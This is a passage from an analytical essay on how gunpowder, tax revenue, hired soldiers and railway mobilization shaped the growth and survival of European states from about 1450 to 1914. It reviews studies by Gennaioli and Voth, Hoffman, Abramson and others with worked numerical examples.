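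Mangini and Petroff next looked at where small territories had merged into larger ones, by dividing the map into half-degree squares and measuring how much border disappeared in each. Before 1600, squares that got a cannon-proof wall at any time after 1450 lost about as much border as the others. After 1600 they lost substantially more. Mangini and Petroff link the delay to the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), the first time that nearly every city in their sample faced a threat of conflict. They may be right, but the evidence would better support a theory about artillery if the change had come sooner after 1525.

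The map also cannot show whether a wall was built before or after the border next to it disappeared, because its last period runs from 1450 to 1800. A city may have joined a state because it needed the wall, or a state may have conquered the city and then built the wall to keep it. France did the latter during its wars with Burgundy, when it tended to seize towns with outdated walls and then modernize the walls.

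The final test used distance from limestone, which builders needed for both stone and mortar. Stone was expensive to move, so if cities paid for their own walls, those near limestone should have built more of them. If states paid, distance should have mattered less. Before 1450, cities further from limestone were less likely to build stone walls, and after 1450 this pattern disappeared. But the effect was small, as doubling the distance lowered the chance of a wall by less than half a percentage point. A simpler fact could also explain why the pattern disappeared. The new fortresses relied heavily on earth, which builders could dig up on the spot.

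All three results fit the theory, but they don't show that expensive fortresses caused states to grow. Rich cities could better afford new walls and were also more tempting to conquer, so wealth could explain why walls and conquest went together. The second test controls for differences in wealth that stayed constant, but not for those that changed over time. The data also don't show who paid for the fortifications, so Antwerp's walls count the same as a fortress that Louis XIV paid for. The map leaves out most of Italy, where the trace italienne began and where Siena fell.

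### Rich cities and weak empires

Mangini and Petroff accept that a city rich enough to build the new walls without outside help could stay independent for longer. They use this to explain the political scientist Scott Abramson's finding that larger states were more likely to be conquered than smaller ones and that many small states survived for centuries. A big city also pays less per inhabitant for its walls than a small town, because a city with four times as many people at the same density needs a wall only twice as long.

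Large states were not automatically safe either. If a ruler could not collect money in the interior and spend it on the frontier, a longer border only gave him more to defend, and an enemy that broke through would find poorly protected cities. A king with four times the duke's land but only a quarter of the tax from each square kilometre would have the same income as the duke but twice as many fortresses to build.

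## Tax revenue as the complement to gunpowder

Once armies relied on guns, a ruler needed cash for trained soldiers, powder and warships as well as fortresses. Fiscal capacity, a state's ability to raise tax revenue, was therefore probably the complement that decided who gained most from gunpowder.

### How gunpowder spread

Chinese alchemists had mixed saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal by the ninth century, and a Chinese military manual of 1044 gave recipes for gunpowder. Soldiers first used it to start fires, then in tubes that shot flame, and by the late thirteenth century in metal guns. The Mongol conquests connected China with the Middle East and Europe and probably helped knowledge of gunpowder spread west, though historians disagree about the route. Europeans were writing about gunpowder by the 1260s and drawing cannon by the 1320s. In 1543 Portuguese travellers brought handguns to Japan,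 where smiths soon made their own.

Armies outside Europe used gunpowder weapons well. The economic historian Philip Hoffman notes in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011) that the Ottomans made high-quality artillery for a long time, perhaps into the 1700s. The Japanese discovered volley fire about twenty years before western Europeans. In volley fire, musketeers stand in rows, and each row reloads after firing while the next steps forward to shoot.

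So gunpowder fits premise (1), that the technology becomes available to many actors, about as well as any weapon does. Yet by the late seventeenth century, if not earlier, Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman armies had fallen behind those of western Europe.

### The military revolution

In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts used the term "military revolution" for changes he dated to the century after 1560. Muskets were slow and inaccurate, so Dutch and then Swedish commanders put their men in long, thin lines and drilled them to fire together or in turn. Soldiers who had learned this were too valuable to send home every autumn, so rulers began to keep them all year. Armies grew, and governments needed more taxes and officials to support them. In *The Military Revolution* (1988), Geoffrey Parker gave more weight to the artillery fortress, because besieging and garrisoning fortresses took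 so many men.

*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) describes how war came to depend on money. Bernardino de Mendoza, a sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat, expected victory to go to "whoever possesses the last escudo". Medieval kings had lived largely off their own estates and could call on vassals who owed them service, but after 1500 rulers increasingly had to pay for their forces. Converted merchant ships made up much of the English fleet that fought the Spanish Armada in 1588. After 1650, navies maintained large numbers of purpose-built warships between wars, as well as dockyards and food stores. In the eighteenth century, even one of the smaller English warships cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Military costs regularly took 80 per cent or more of government spending.

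Historians disagree about when the main military changes happened and about cause and effect. Jeremy Black dates the greatest changes to after 1660 and thinks that stronger governments made larger armies possible, more than the other way round. If he is right, a link between tax revenue and military strength need not mean that gunpowder weapons led states to develop their tax systems.

### A model of two rulers

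Medieval Europe, China in the fifth to third centuries BC and Bali before colonial rule all had plenty of wars without developing strong states. Gennaioli and Voth built a model to explain why war led to strong states in Europe after 1500, and why it did so only in some countries.

Suppose one ruler is at peace, and in each district of his country a local nobleman collects the taxes and keeps them. Merchants who trade between two districts pay in both, which reduces trade. If the ruler takes over a district's taxes, trade grows and the tax money goes to him. But the nobleman resists, and the ruler has to buy him off or fight him. The ruler begins with the noblemen who resist least, so each further district costs more than the last. Raising revenue of R costs him c × R² in total, where c is high in a country with deep regional, ethnic or religious divisions.

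The ruler pays this cost once and then collects R in each of two periods, so he maximises 2R − cR² by setting R = 1/c. A country with twice the internal resistance therefore raises half the revenue.

With a second ruler in the model, war breaks out with probability θ. In a war, each ruler spends his first period's revenue on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second period. In peace, the ability to collect one more coin per period is worth two coins. In a war between equals, the ruler spends the first coin on his army and has an even chance of keeping the second, so the return on building a tax system falls by three-quarters, to half a coin on average.

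There is also a gain, because the extra coin improves the ruler's chance of winning both countries' revenue. How much it improves depends on λ, which Gennaioli and Voth call money sensitivity. If the two armies have equal numbers of men, λ is the same thing as m in the contest formula, with tax revenue as the resource. That formula becomes hard to solve in this setting when λ is above 1, so for higher values they replace its curve with a straight line:

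p = ½ + λ × (the ruler's revenue − his rival's revenue)

Each ruler's best choice is then:

R = (1 − ¾θ) / (c − λθ)

The ¾θ term is the loss just described, multiplied by the chance of war. The λθ term is the incentive to win. If λ equals ¾c, the two terms cancel and R equals its peacetime level of 1/c. If λ is higher, the threat of war makes the ruler raise more than he would in peace, and if it is lower, he raises less. A divided country has a higher c, so λ must be higher there before the threat of war increases taxation.

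The model therefore has three regimes. In the following example, the probability of war is one-half and c is 10 per cent higher in the divided country.

| What a revenue lead of 10 adds to the chance of winning | Cohesive country's revenue | Divided country's revenue | Cohesive country's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 91 | – |
| 4 percentage points | 78 | 69 | 53% |
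| 8 percentage points | 104 | 89 | 62% |
| 9 percentage points | 114 | 96 | 66% |

At 4 points, both countries raise less revenue than in peacetime. Even the richer ruler may well lose, so he has little reason to build up revenue that a poorer neighbour could seize. At 8 points, the cohesive country raises more than in peacetime, while the divided one still raises less. At 9 points, both raise more as they race each other. In this example the countries respond differently between 7.5 and 8.25 points, and that range would be wider if they differed more.

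Divergence can go further if the divided country is also less effective on the battlefield. A rise in λ may then lead its ruler to cut his revenue, because his chance of winning a war is too small to justify a fight with his own nobles. Gennaioli and Voth also let rulers decide whether to attack. When money matters little, the poorer ruler is the one who gains from starting a war, since he has a fair chance of taking a richer country, but when it matters a lot, the richer ruler attacks and large states grow by conquest.

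The exact boundaries depend on the straight-line assumption. Under the original contest formula, two equal countries raise more tax under threat of war only if λ is above 3, which means war is very decisive. The model also assumes that every country is the same size. The advantage goes to rulers who face less resistance at home, and they may not have the most land or people.

### The evidence from 374 battles

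Gennaioli and Voth compared the outcomes of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 with the tax revenues of the two sides. Before 1650 the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue didn't help. Some battles were draws, so the poorer side did not necessarily win the rest. After 1650 the richer power usually won, and its chances improved as its lead grew. At the largest leads it was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent.

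Gennaioli and Voth then ran a regression on the 257 battles with enough data, controlling for population, allies and whether the battle was at sea. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in relative revenue raised the richer side's probability of winning from about 0.55 to 0.63. They call these figures odds, but the odds rise from 1.2 to 1.7. A lead in population made no consistent difference. This may be the most useful result for the argument about complements, since it suggests that a king with many subjects gained little from them in battle unless he could tax them.

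The regression also gives a rough value for decisiveness, which is m in the contest formula. It implies that a side with an otherwise even chance of winning a battle would have a 62 per cent chance with twice the revenue, which corresponds to an m of about 0.7. The estimate for the years after 1650 implies 67 per cent, or an m of about 1. These values are low, but a war usually contains many battles and sieges, and a small advantage in each can add up.

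There is reasonable evidence that richer powers won more often over the three centuries. The evidence that money started to matter more around 1650 is much weaker, and the simple comparison of winners makes it look stronger than it is. Only 38 battles in the regressions date from before 1650, against 215 from later. The effect of revenue is 0.45 in the early group and 0.62 in the late one, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Gennaioli and Voth describe the later effect as highly significant, but in their table it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

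Taxation grew much more in some states than in others. In 1500 the average person in England paid the equivalent of 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages in tax each year, and by 1780 they paid 15.5 days. In the Ottoman Empire the figure fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. Poland's total revenue went from half of England's to a twentieth, and its neighbours then divided the country between them. Army sizes also diverged. The Ottoman forces grew from about 140,000 men in 1550 to 150,000 in 1780, while the French grew from 57,000 to 268,000.

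Gennaioli and Voth's tax data also fit the idea that divided states dropped out of military competition. They rated states as cohesive or divided by combining land area, ethnic or linguistic diversity, and the number of separate states that had existed on the same territory in 1300. They then compared taxes relative to wages from one half-century to the next. Before 1650, this ratio never fell in cohesive states and fell in about one case in eight in divided states. After 1650, it fell in one case in eight in cohesive states and one in three in divided states. When there was a lot of war nearby, both kinds of state lagged in raising taxes before 1650, but only divided states did afterwards.

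These comparisons rest on few cases, and the main regression on tax has only 53 observations. It uses only one value of λ for each period, so anything else that grew over time, such as trade, could produce a similar result. Winning a war could also raise revenue by bringing in new taxpayers. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and then more than doubled the province's revenue. Gennaioli and Voth say they aim to check whether the correlations fit their theory, not to identify what caused states to grow.

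The results also complicate premise (3), that larger actors get the complement more cheaply or gain more from it. No state with a very large territory collected much tax per head. Distance made tax collection harder, and a big state was more likely to contain regions with their own laws and loyalties. Spain taxed Castile heavily, but its attempts to extend those taxes to its other lands encouraged those lands to break away. A large state could still have more total revenue, but for size to be an advantage overall, economies of scale in war had to outweigh what looks like a disadvantage of scale in taxation.

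### Cheaper guns and costlier wars

Guns became cheaper even as war became more expensive. Hoffman compared the prices of weapons in England and France with the prices of the labour, metal, wood and other inputs used to make them. If a gun becomes cheaper and its inputs don't, gunmakers must have become more productive. He estimated that productivity in French artillery grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1463 and 1785. This was fast for a pre-industrial economy, where growth in large sectors rarely exceeded 0.1 per cent a year over long periods. Over 322 years, growth at that rate would cut the resources needed to make a cannon to about a seventh. Part of the saving came from the switch from bronze to cast iron, which cut the price of an equivalent gun by between a third and two-thirds.

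The estimates vary widely, from 0.1 per cent a year for French muskets to 1.4 per cent for English artillery between 1382 and 1439. When Hoffman used the price of spades as the comparison for the English artillery instead, he got 2.4 per cent, based on ten prices. The musket figures are probably too low, because they ignore improvements in quality. Hoffman estimates that in about 1600 a French musketeer fired one shot a minute and half his shots misfired. Only 40 per cent of the infantry had firearms, so the average was one successful shot per soldier every five minutes. By 1750, he estimates, every infantryman had a flintlock musket and could fire three times a minute with a third of the shots failing. That gave two successful shots per soldier every minute, ten times the rate in 1600.

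Cheaper guns probably helped small states and rebels to arm themselves, as Orwell's rule would lead us to expect. But as guns became cheaper, pay, food, training, fortresses and ships made up a larger share of the cost of fighting, and cheaper muskets did not reduce those expenses. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a survey of the economic history of war, Eloranta and Hoffman treat stronger states and new ways of raising money as a key part of Europe's rise, alongside technology and repeated warfare.

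### Hoffman's tournament

Gunpowder was invented in China, but European armies came to use it best. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) explains this with a tournament model in which rulers learn by fighting.

In a simple version, two rulers compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides how much military strength to buy, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total strength. If strength costs them the same, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so each gains 25 on average. If one ruler finds it so hard to raise taxes that strength costs him three times as much, each does best to spend about 19. The weaker ruler then has one chance in four of winning and gains only about 6 on average. If he must also pay a fixed cost of 10 to set up an army and a tax office, he will stay out.

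Gunpowder technology improves as rulers spend on it, because paying for more guns gives gunners and gunmakers more chances to find improvements, which rivals can then copy. The technology therefore advances fastest where evenly matched rulers fight often, over large prizes, and mainly with gunpowder. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries. Japan's wars largely ended after the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, so its rulers had much less reason to pay for better guns. China often fought nomads on horseback, against whom early firearms were less useful.

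In both models, rulers who can raise money cheaply have an advantage, but the models differ on what happens if one ruler wins. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, a few strong states can absorb the weak when the outcome of war depends heavily on money. In Hoffman's, a victory that removed every serious rival would also remove the reason to improve military technology. Europe never had a single winner. According to Daudin (2016), who reviewed Hoffman's later book, Hoffman traces this to political and religious history. Centuries of war after the fall of Rome produced elites who valued glory, and the western Church worked against the rise of one dominant power. These are broad claims about a single continent, and the EH.Net review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* calls the book's empirical foundation partial.

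### The gunpowder empires and their critics

In the 1970s and 1980s, the University of Chicago historians Marshall Hodgson and William McNeill popularized the term "gunpowder empires" for the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal states. A central government with siege guns could threaten to knock down a provincial lord's castle if he stopped paying taxes. On this account, guns concentrated power within the state as well as helping it to conquer its neighbours, even though both sides knew how to make them.

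Later historians found that the three empires did not fit this description equally well. The Safavids founded their empire in 1501 with tribal cavalry, and in 1514 they lost the battle of Chaldiran to an Ottoman army with many more guns. Rudi Matthee has argued that artillery never became very important in Safavid Iran, where distances were long and few cities had strong walls. Babur, the first Mughal emperor, used guns to win at Panipat in 1526. But Douglas Streusand argues that the Mughals could not take strong forts quickly with cannon, so sieges often ended in a bargain with the defenders. Dirk Kolff describes a north Indian countryside full of armed peasants, whom the Mughals never managed to disarm. The Ottomans fit best, at least early on, although stagnant tax revenue may help explain why they later fell behind.

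Peter Lorge's *The Asian Military Revolution* (2008) takes the objection further. Before it had guns, China already had large, paid infantry armies, drill, and officials who collected taxes and supplied the troops. Lorge argues that European rulers were adopting practices China already knew, and that Asian societies fitted guns into their own ways of fighting without turning into European-style states. Local conditions also mattered, since Chinese cities, as Tonio Andrade points out, had very thick walls of packed earth that early cannon could hardly damage.

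Lorge's history is strong evidence against the idea that gunpowder by itself creates a modern state. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a state needs money and organization to get the most out of gunpowder, because China had both before it had guns. But a bureaucracy does not guarantee revenue. According to Gennaioli and Voth, taxes under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) were low, imperial officials stayed out of the villages, and most local offices resubmitted old tax reports as new ones. By the 1640s the government could not pay its soldiers. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, and the Manchus, a much smaller people from the north-east, then conquered the country.

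The Ming's unpaid armies fit the argument that tax revenue was the scarce complement to gunpowder. The Manchu victory fits it less well, because the Manchus started with far less revenue than the Ming. They gained cannon and trained gunners when Chinese commanders defected to them in the 1630s, and other Ming generals later joined them with whole armies.

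## When military strength can be hired: the survival of small states

The Manchus gained gunners when Chinese commanders changed sides, but European rulers could usually hire theirs. A city with enough money could hire a foreign captain and his men for a summer, and so field a trained army even if its own population was too small to raise one. If such armies were good enough, premise (4) fails for any small state that could afford them, and many small states should have survived the spread of gunpowder.

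### Tilly's thesis

The American sociologist Charles Tilly was the best-known defender of the view that war gave Europe its large states. "War made the state, and the state made war," he wrote in 1975. In a working paper, he argued that rulers who wanted to fight had to extract resources from the people they controlled and help the merchants who could lend to them grow rich. The tax offices and armies these rulers built became the core of national states, which they had not been trying to create.

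Tilly also thought that war favoured large states, because as it became more expensive, they could pay for it and take land from small ones, which helped them pay for the next war. He estimated that Europe had 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The count depends on what qualifies as independent. The review essay *Millennium of European State Formation* puts it at over 1,000 around the year 900 or 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century, and calls the process Darwinist.

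Tilly's 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, describes more than one way to build a state. Russian rulers had few rich towns to tax and relied on force. Venice relied on money, while France and England combined the two. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) argues that "more war, more state" is a plausible reading of Tilly's early work but not of this book. He still thought, however, that war eventually grew too large for the city-states.

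### Abramson's count of every state

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson checked this against a map of every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counts a territory as a state if it is free of foreign occupation, can collect taxes, and has its own executive. Lands that share a ruler count as one state. Lübeck therefore counts as a state from 1226, when it gained the right to tax, and Brittany counts as one until France absorbed it. He counts the members of a league of cities rather than the league itself.

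The median state, the one in the middle when states are ranked by size, covered about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 but only about 290 in 1790, the area of a square 17 kilometres across. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, which seems to support Tilly, but a few enormous states pull this average up. For most of the period, more than three-quarters of states were smaller than the average.

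Some of this fall has little to do with war. Nassau, a county in western Germany, was a single state until 1255, when two brothers divided it. One of the halves split into three after its ruler died in 1303. Inheritance had turned one state into four much smaller ones, which is not evidence that small states could defend themselves.

Abramson's finding that small states were more likely to survive than large ones is harder to explain away. Mangini and Petroff attribute this pattern to rich cities. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. Abramson found no statistically significant change in the pattern during the military revolution.

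However, the trend varied by region. In a belt from the Low Countries through western Germany to northern Italy, where most of the rich towns were, states kept becoming smaller and more numerous. Elsewhere, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth. Siege guns and artillery fortresses spread at roughly the same time, so the new weapons may have favoured large states except where rich cities prevented this.

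### What a rich city could buy

Abramson attributes the pattern to urban wealth. He argues that before mass conscription, a ruler could buy soldiers as well as guns, so a large population gave little military advantage. A city could hire an Italian *condottiere* (a contractor who supplied troops) or a colonel from the German state of Hesse, along with his men, for a single campaign.

Hiring soldiers lets a small state avoid a fixed cost. Suppose a trained regiment costs 90,000 coins to raise, lasts ten years, and costs another 10,000 a year to keep. A city with its own regiment pays 190,000 coins over the decade, even if it fights in only one summer. A captain who finds work for the regiment in eight of the ten summers can break even by charging 23,750 for each. The city then pays an eighth as much for its one summer of fighting, because the captain spreads the fixed cost over several customers,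 much as a company that rents out computing power does. A king who is at war every summer would pay 237,500 to hire the regiment, so it is cheaper for him to keep his own.

The city still needs money, and some cities had a lot. According to Abramson, Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 per cent more revenue than France, and more than twice as much as either England or Spain. City-states could also borrow more easily. Genoa raised an army of 40,000 in 1295, whereas the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had about 14,000 men. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two armies were more than 150 years apart.

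Venice had less territory than France, but if revenue buys strength, it was the larger power. The battles that Gennaioli and Voth studied imply a decisiveness of about 0.7, and at that value a side with 60 per cent more revenue wins about 58 per cent of the time. Their battles come from later centuries, so this is only a rough guide. Venice's survival is therefore evidence against the idea that land and people decide wars, and it fits quite well with the idea that tax revenue was the scarce complement.

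Having the money to raise an army did not guarantee effective command. The Swabian League, an association of southern German towns, raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army, partly because it had no single commander and some forty representatives of the towns had to approve each manoeuvre.

Abramson also tested whether towns caused small states or just grew up in them. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and used slow changes in temperature, which affected how much wheat the land could grow and so how many townspeople it could feed. Rulers had no obvious reason to found or abolish states in response to these changes. In these tests, doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 states.

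This is good evidence that towns helped keep Europe divided, but the data don't show how, because they cover towns and borders but not armies. The argument about hired soldiers rests on individual cases such as Venice and Genoa, and most small states were very different. A German county of 290 square kilometres could not have hired an army to match France's. It may have survived because it had powerful allies, because its neighbours would not let each other take it, or because it was not worth fighting a war over.

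### Matching borders to wars

Abramson compared the sizes of states but did not look at which had fought. Other political scientists have since combined his border data with a list of 346 wars between states, and defend a moderate version of Tilly's thesis for 1490 to 1790. For each five-year period, they worked out which states had gained land from which others, and whether the two had just been at war.

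They object that the median gives a tiny abbey as much weight as Russia. Their own measure of territorial concentration is the probability that two points chosen at random lie in the same state. They calculate it by squaring each state's share of the land and adding the results. The probability rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is equivalent to going from eleven states of equal size to between four and five.

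War accounted for much of the growth of the largest states. Prussia grew mainly by conquest, as did Russia from the mid-sixteenth century. The Habsburgs first expanded through marriage, but after the Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1683 they conquered large territories in the south-east. France was an exception, gaining slightly more land peacefully than through war. These figures probably understate the role of force, because they count land given up under threat as a peaceful transfer.

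Conquest also seems to have led to further conquest. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German lands it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. More generally, states that had already gained land in war went on to gain more. This holds even when comparing the same two states at different times. But comparing each state's total gains at different times gives an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

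The same research helps explain why Abramson found that large states died more often. Small states were far more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but less likely to in peacetime. A state can disappear peacefully when one ruler inherits two countries and merges them, and Abramson's method counts the absorbed country as dead. His figures show that size did not guarantee a long life, but not that small states were safer in war.

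None of this isolates the effect of weapons, because the study links war to territorial growth without comparing states that had good artillery with states that didn't. The study also acknowledges that cause and effect run both ways, since war enlarged states and large states started more wars.

### How both findings can be true

In a hypothetical example, ten states start with 10 units of land each. Three expand to 30 units each, two of their neighbours disappear, and the other five survive with 2 units each. The table compares this with the European figures.

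| Measure | Ten-state example | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 → 8 | 263 → 215 (1490–1790) |
| Average size | 10 → 12.5 units | 33,000 → 71,000 km² (1400–1790) |
| Median size | 10 → 2 units | 15,100 → 290 km² (1100–1790) |
| Chance that two random points are in the same state | 10% → 27% | 9% → 23% (1490–1790) |

The typical state shrank, and three states now hold nine-tenths of the land. The concentration of land matters more for the argument about weapons, because step (5) is about where power gathers and does not require every small state to vanish. But a small state's own citizens would care more about what happened to the typical state, and five of the seven states that did not expand still exist.

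Tilly's estimates suggest that the number of states fell faster before the French Revolution than it did. In Abramson's data, the number fell by less than a fifth in the three centuries after 1490. Although the two counts define states differently, most of the fall to 25 states must have come after 1790. A different historical atlas that continues past 1790 shows that territorial concentration rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century.

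The concentration of territory in Europe peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War and had fallen to 0.17 by the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. It fell even though tanks, bombers and nuclear weapons cost far more than cannon, so expensive weapons do not always produce large states. Nationalism and norms against conquest probably explain much of the fall. Territory had also become a poorer guide to military power, because a small country could rely on a large ally for protection.

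### Learning only from the winners

Much of the evidence that war favours large states comes from the histories of large states that won. Suppose twenty rulers each stake their country on a war of conquest. Four end up ruling great powers and sixteen lose everything. A historian who studies only the four will find a successful war behind each of them, and may conclude that conquest is how states grow, even though it failed for most of the rulers who tried it.

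Abramson makes this criticism of scholars who study state formation through the great powers, and it also applies to arguments about weapons. France's siege train is a favourite example, but the dukes of Burgundy also had fine artillery and a rich territory, and their state did not last. A fair test has to include states that bought the guns and still lost, and states that survived without them.

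The research linking borders to wars partly answers this objection, because its statistics cover every state on Abramson's map, including the losers, although its detailed histories cover four winners (Prussia, France, Austria and Russia). Both sides still rely on evidence from Europe, where no conqueror ever absorbed all the other states. One did in China, so a theory based on European cases may underestimate how far concentration can go.

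### When hiring stops working

A complement that small actors can hire weakens the advantage of size, but only while someone will sell it and the market can supply as much as they need. In the regiment example, the captain could charge so little because his customers fought in different summers. Hiring is least reliable in a general war, when a small state needs it most, because all the customers want the regiment at once. One of them, probably the richest, gets it, and the others have no army.

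The supply of soldiers for hire may also shrink. Once a captain enters a king's permanent service, the king's neighbours can no longer hire him, and by the time of the French Revolution most of the great powers had professional standing armies. Abramson's account, in which anyone with money could match a king, probably fits the fifteenth century better than the eighteenth.

Once France began to conscript its population in the 1790s, its rivals needed larger armies than private contractors could provide. A rich city could still pay soldiers well, but it could not find enough of them to hire. Territorial concentration rose sharply at about this time, as we would expect if hired troops had been protecting small states. This is weak evidence, though, because much else in European politics changed in the same years.

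The small states' advantage may also have ended for reasons largely unrelated to soldiers. In a model from *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2019), a ruler's control weakens with distance from the capital. City-states break away at the edges of large realms and prosper, because a small government there can both control its territory and respect the law. As trade and production grow, good government becomes more valuable, and large states can eventually afford the officials and courts to provide it over a wide area. They then absorb the city-states. The number of states in the paper's yearly map of European borders from 1000 to 1850 broadly matches the predicted rise and fall.

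## Railways, conscription and the capacity to mobilize

By the 1860s a great power could send several hundred thousand trained men to a frontier within weeks, and no contractor had an army that large for hire. Every European state could obtain the technology. Gunmakers in several countries could produce breech-loading rifles, which a soldier can reload lying down, and Britain had long supplied railway machinery to the Continent. France even imported a third of its locomotives from Germany, its main rival, in the years before 1914, according to Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992).

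A state could not buy mobilization capacity at short notice. This capacity is the number of trained people a state can call up, move and supply in a given time. Prussia had more of it than Austria or France, although both had more people.

Railways mattered so much because earlier armies had lived largely off the land they crossed. In *When demigods rode rails*, van Creveld (2023) recounts that one French officer accused Napoleon of letting 300,000 men starve in Russia. Bringing food from further away took many animals. In the American Civil War, according to Kelley (2022) in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, a supply wagon carried two tons, half of it fodder, and six mules pulled it fifteen miles a day. A freight train could carry 150 tons at five times the speed, so one train did the work of 375 wagons, even if the fodder is counted as cargo.

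Railways made a large population a greater military advantage. Suppose a district can feed 100,000 soldiers. A kingdom of 40 million people and a kingdom of 10 million can each keep an army of about that size there, and the larger kingdom's extra people are useful mainly as taxpayers and replacements. If trains can bring food for any number of soldiers, and each kingdom sends 5 per cent of its people, the larger kingdom has an army of 2 million and the smaller one has 500,000.

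### Short service and trained reserves

Conscription itself was old. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, find that Sweden had it in 1617 and that France used it on and off from 1636. But rich men could usually avoid it or pay someone to go in their place. Revolutionary France stopped this in 1793, then Napoleon allowed replacements again. Between his time and 1868, Prussia was the only great power with universal conscription, meaning that the law gave property owners no exemption and did not let them buy a replacement. (In practice, many richer Prussians still found ways out.)

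Conscripts who serve for a few years and then go home become a trained reserve. Suppose one state takes 70,000 recruits a year, keeps them for three years and can recall them for another four. A second state takes 30,000 a year and keeps them for seven. Both have 210,000 men to pay and feed in peacetime. In a war, ignoring deaths and illness, the first state can field 490,000 men, while the second still has 210,000.

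Most powers nevertheless preferred long service after 1815. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, many officers, including some of Napoleon's marshals, thought that his huge conscript armies had fought less well than his smaller early ones, and that heavier firepower called for soldiers with years of practice. Prussia took a risk by relying on men who had spent the past few years on farms and in workshops.

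### From the depot to the frontier

Mobilization begins with an order, which by the 1860s could go out by telegraph. Reservists leave their jobs and report to a depot, where their regiment keeps uniforms and rifles for them. The regiment fills up to its wartime strength, collects horses and wagons, and boards its assigned train at a station. At the railhead, the last station the army can use, soldiers unload the guns and horses, and the empty train has to go back before the next one arrives. The men then march, and wagons bring their food from the railhead.

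A delay at any stage holds up the trains behind it, so an army has to plan its rail movements before the war. In Prussia the general staff, a permanent body of officers under Helmuth von Moltke, did this planning. Prussia had used trains in its annual mobilization exercises since 1859. In 1870 a commission of soldiers and civilian officials supervised each railway line and cut back ordinary traffic, according to HistoryNet.

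The number of railway lines also limits how fast an army can gather. Suppose an army of 420,000 needs one train for every 300 men and their equipment, and a line can take 14 trains a day. The army needs 1,400 trains, which would take 100 days on a single line, 20 days on five and 10 on ten. Going from six lines to seven saves a little over two days. Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance* quotes a similar estimate by Moltke, that one more railway across the country would make two days' difference in gathering an army. He preferred building railways to fortresses.

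### Prussia against Austria and France

In 1866, Moltke expected to bring 285,000 men to the Austrian frontier in 25 days over five railway lines. He thought Austria, with one line, would need 45 days to assemble 200,000. The Prussian armies entered Bohemia from several directions and converged on the Austrians on foot. According to *The Franco-Prussian War* (Wawro, 2004), a quarter of a million Prussians defeated an Austrian army of nearly the same size at Königgrätz on 3 July, and the Austrians lost 44,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Besides its railways, Prussia had the advantage of breech-loading rifles, while the Austrians still loaded theirs from the muzzle.

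Many small states then disappeared. Prussia annexed Hanover, Frankfurt and Nassau, among others, and brought Saxony, Lübeck and the rest of the north into a confederation under its control. Its army grew from 70 infantry regiments to 105, partly by taking over its neighbours' regiments.

France was a harder opponent, with a better rifle than Prussia's and 38 million people in 1870, compared with 30 million in the North German Confederation. But Wawro writes that universal conscription gave the North Germans an army a third larger, which works out to about 1.7 times as many soldiers per inhabitant.

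French railways were probably better too. Van Creveld, whom Weapons and Warfare quotes, judged them better than the German ones on almost every count. The Germans tended to lay single rather than double track, as Mitchell notes. A single-track line carries fewer trains because those coming back have to wait for others to pass. (Wawro calls Prussia's network more extensive than France's, but he credits Prussia with 5,000 miles of track and France with 10,000.)

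The Germans had nine railway lines to the frontier, six for Prussia's forces and three for its southern allies. Weapons and Warfare reports that nearly 400,000 men were at the border 18 days after mobilization began, two days ahead of Moltke's plan. HistoryNet reports that nearly half a million moved in 11 days. The two figures may be counted from different dates, since most troop trains could leave only after the reservists had reported for duty.

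France also moved men quickly, sending nearly 190,000 soldiers east on about 600 trains in the first eleven days. But the Germans filled up their regiments before sending them to the frontier, while French regiments left before their reservists had joined them. The reservists then had to find their regiments, and thousands of men reached the area around Metz and Strasbourg without officers or food. Several private companies ran the railways, and nobody had settled whether army officers or railway staff should unload the trains. France had passed a law in 1868 to reorganize its army on Prussian lines, but had barely begun to carry it out.

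France had the rifles, the railways and the people, so its slow start is good evidence that trained reserves and planning were the scarce complement. It is weaker evidence about why France lost the war. The London Review of Books notes that Wawro's history concentrates on the failures of commanders who were under great stress and short of information.

Prussia's success doesn't fit premise (3) well, because the smaller power had more of the complement. But its rivals could copy the system. France ended paid replacements in 1872 and later planned nearly 8,000 kilometres of extra railway, partly for military use. Once both sides had reserves and timetables, population size mattered again. In 1870 the German states that fought fielded half a million men, about 1.3 per cent of their population. In August 1914 Germany called up roughly 3.8 million, between 5 and 6 per cent of its people. France,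 with about 40 million inhabitants to Germany's 67 million, called up about 9 per cent to keep pace.

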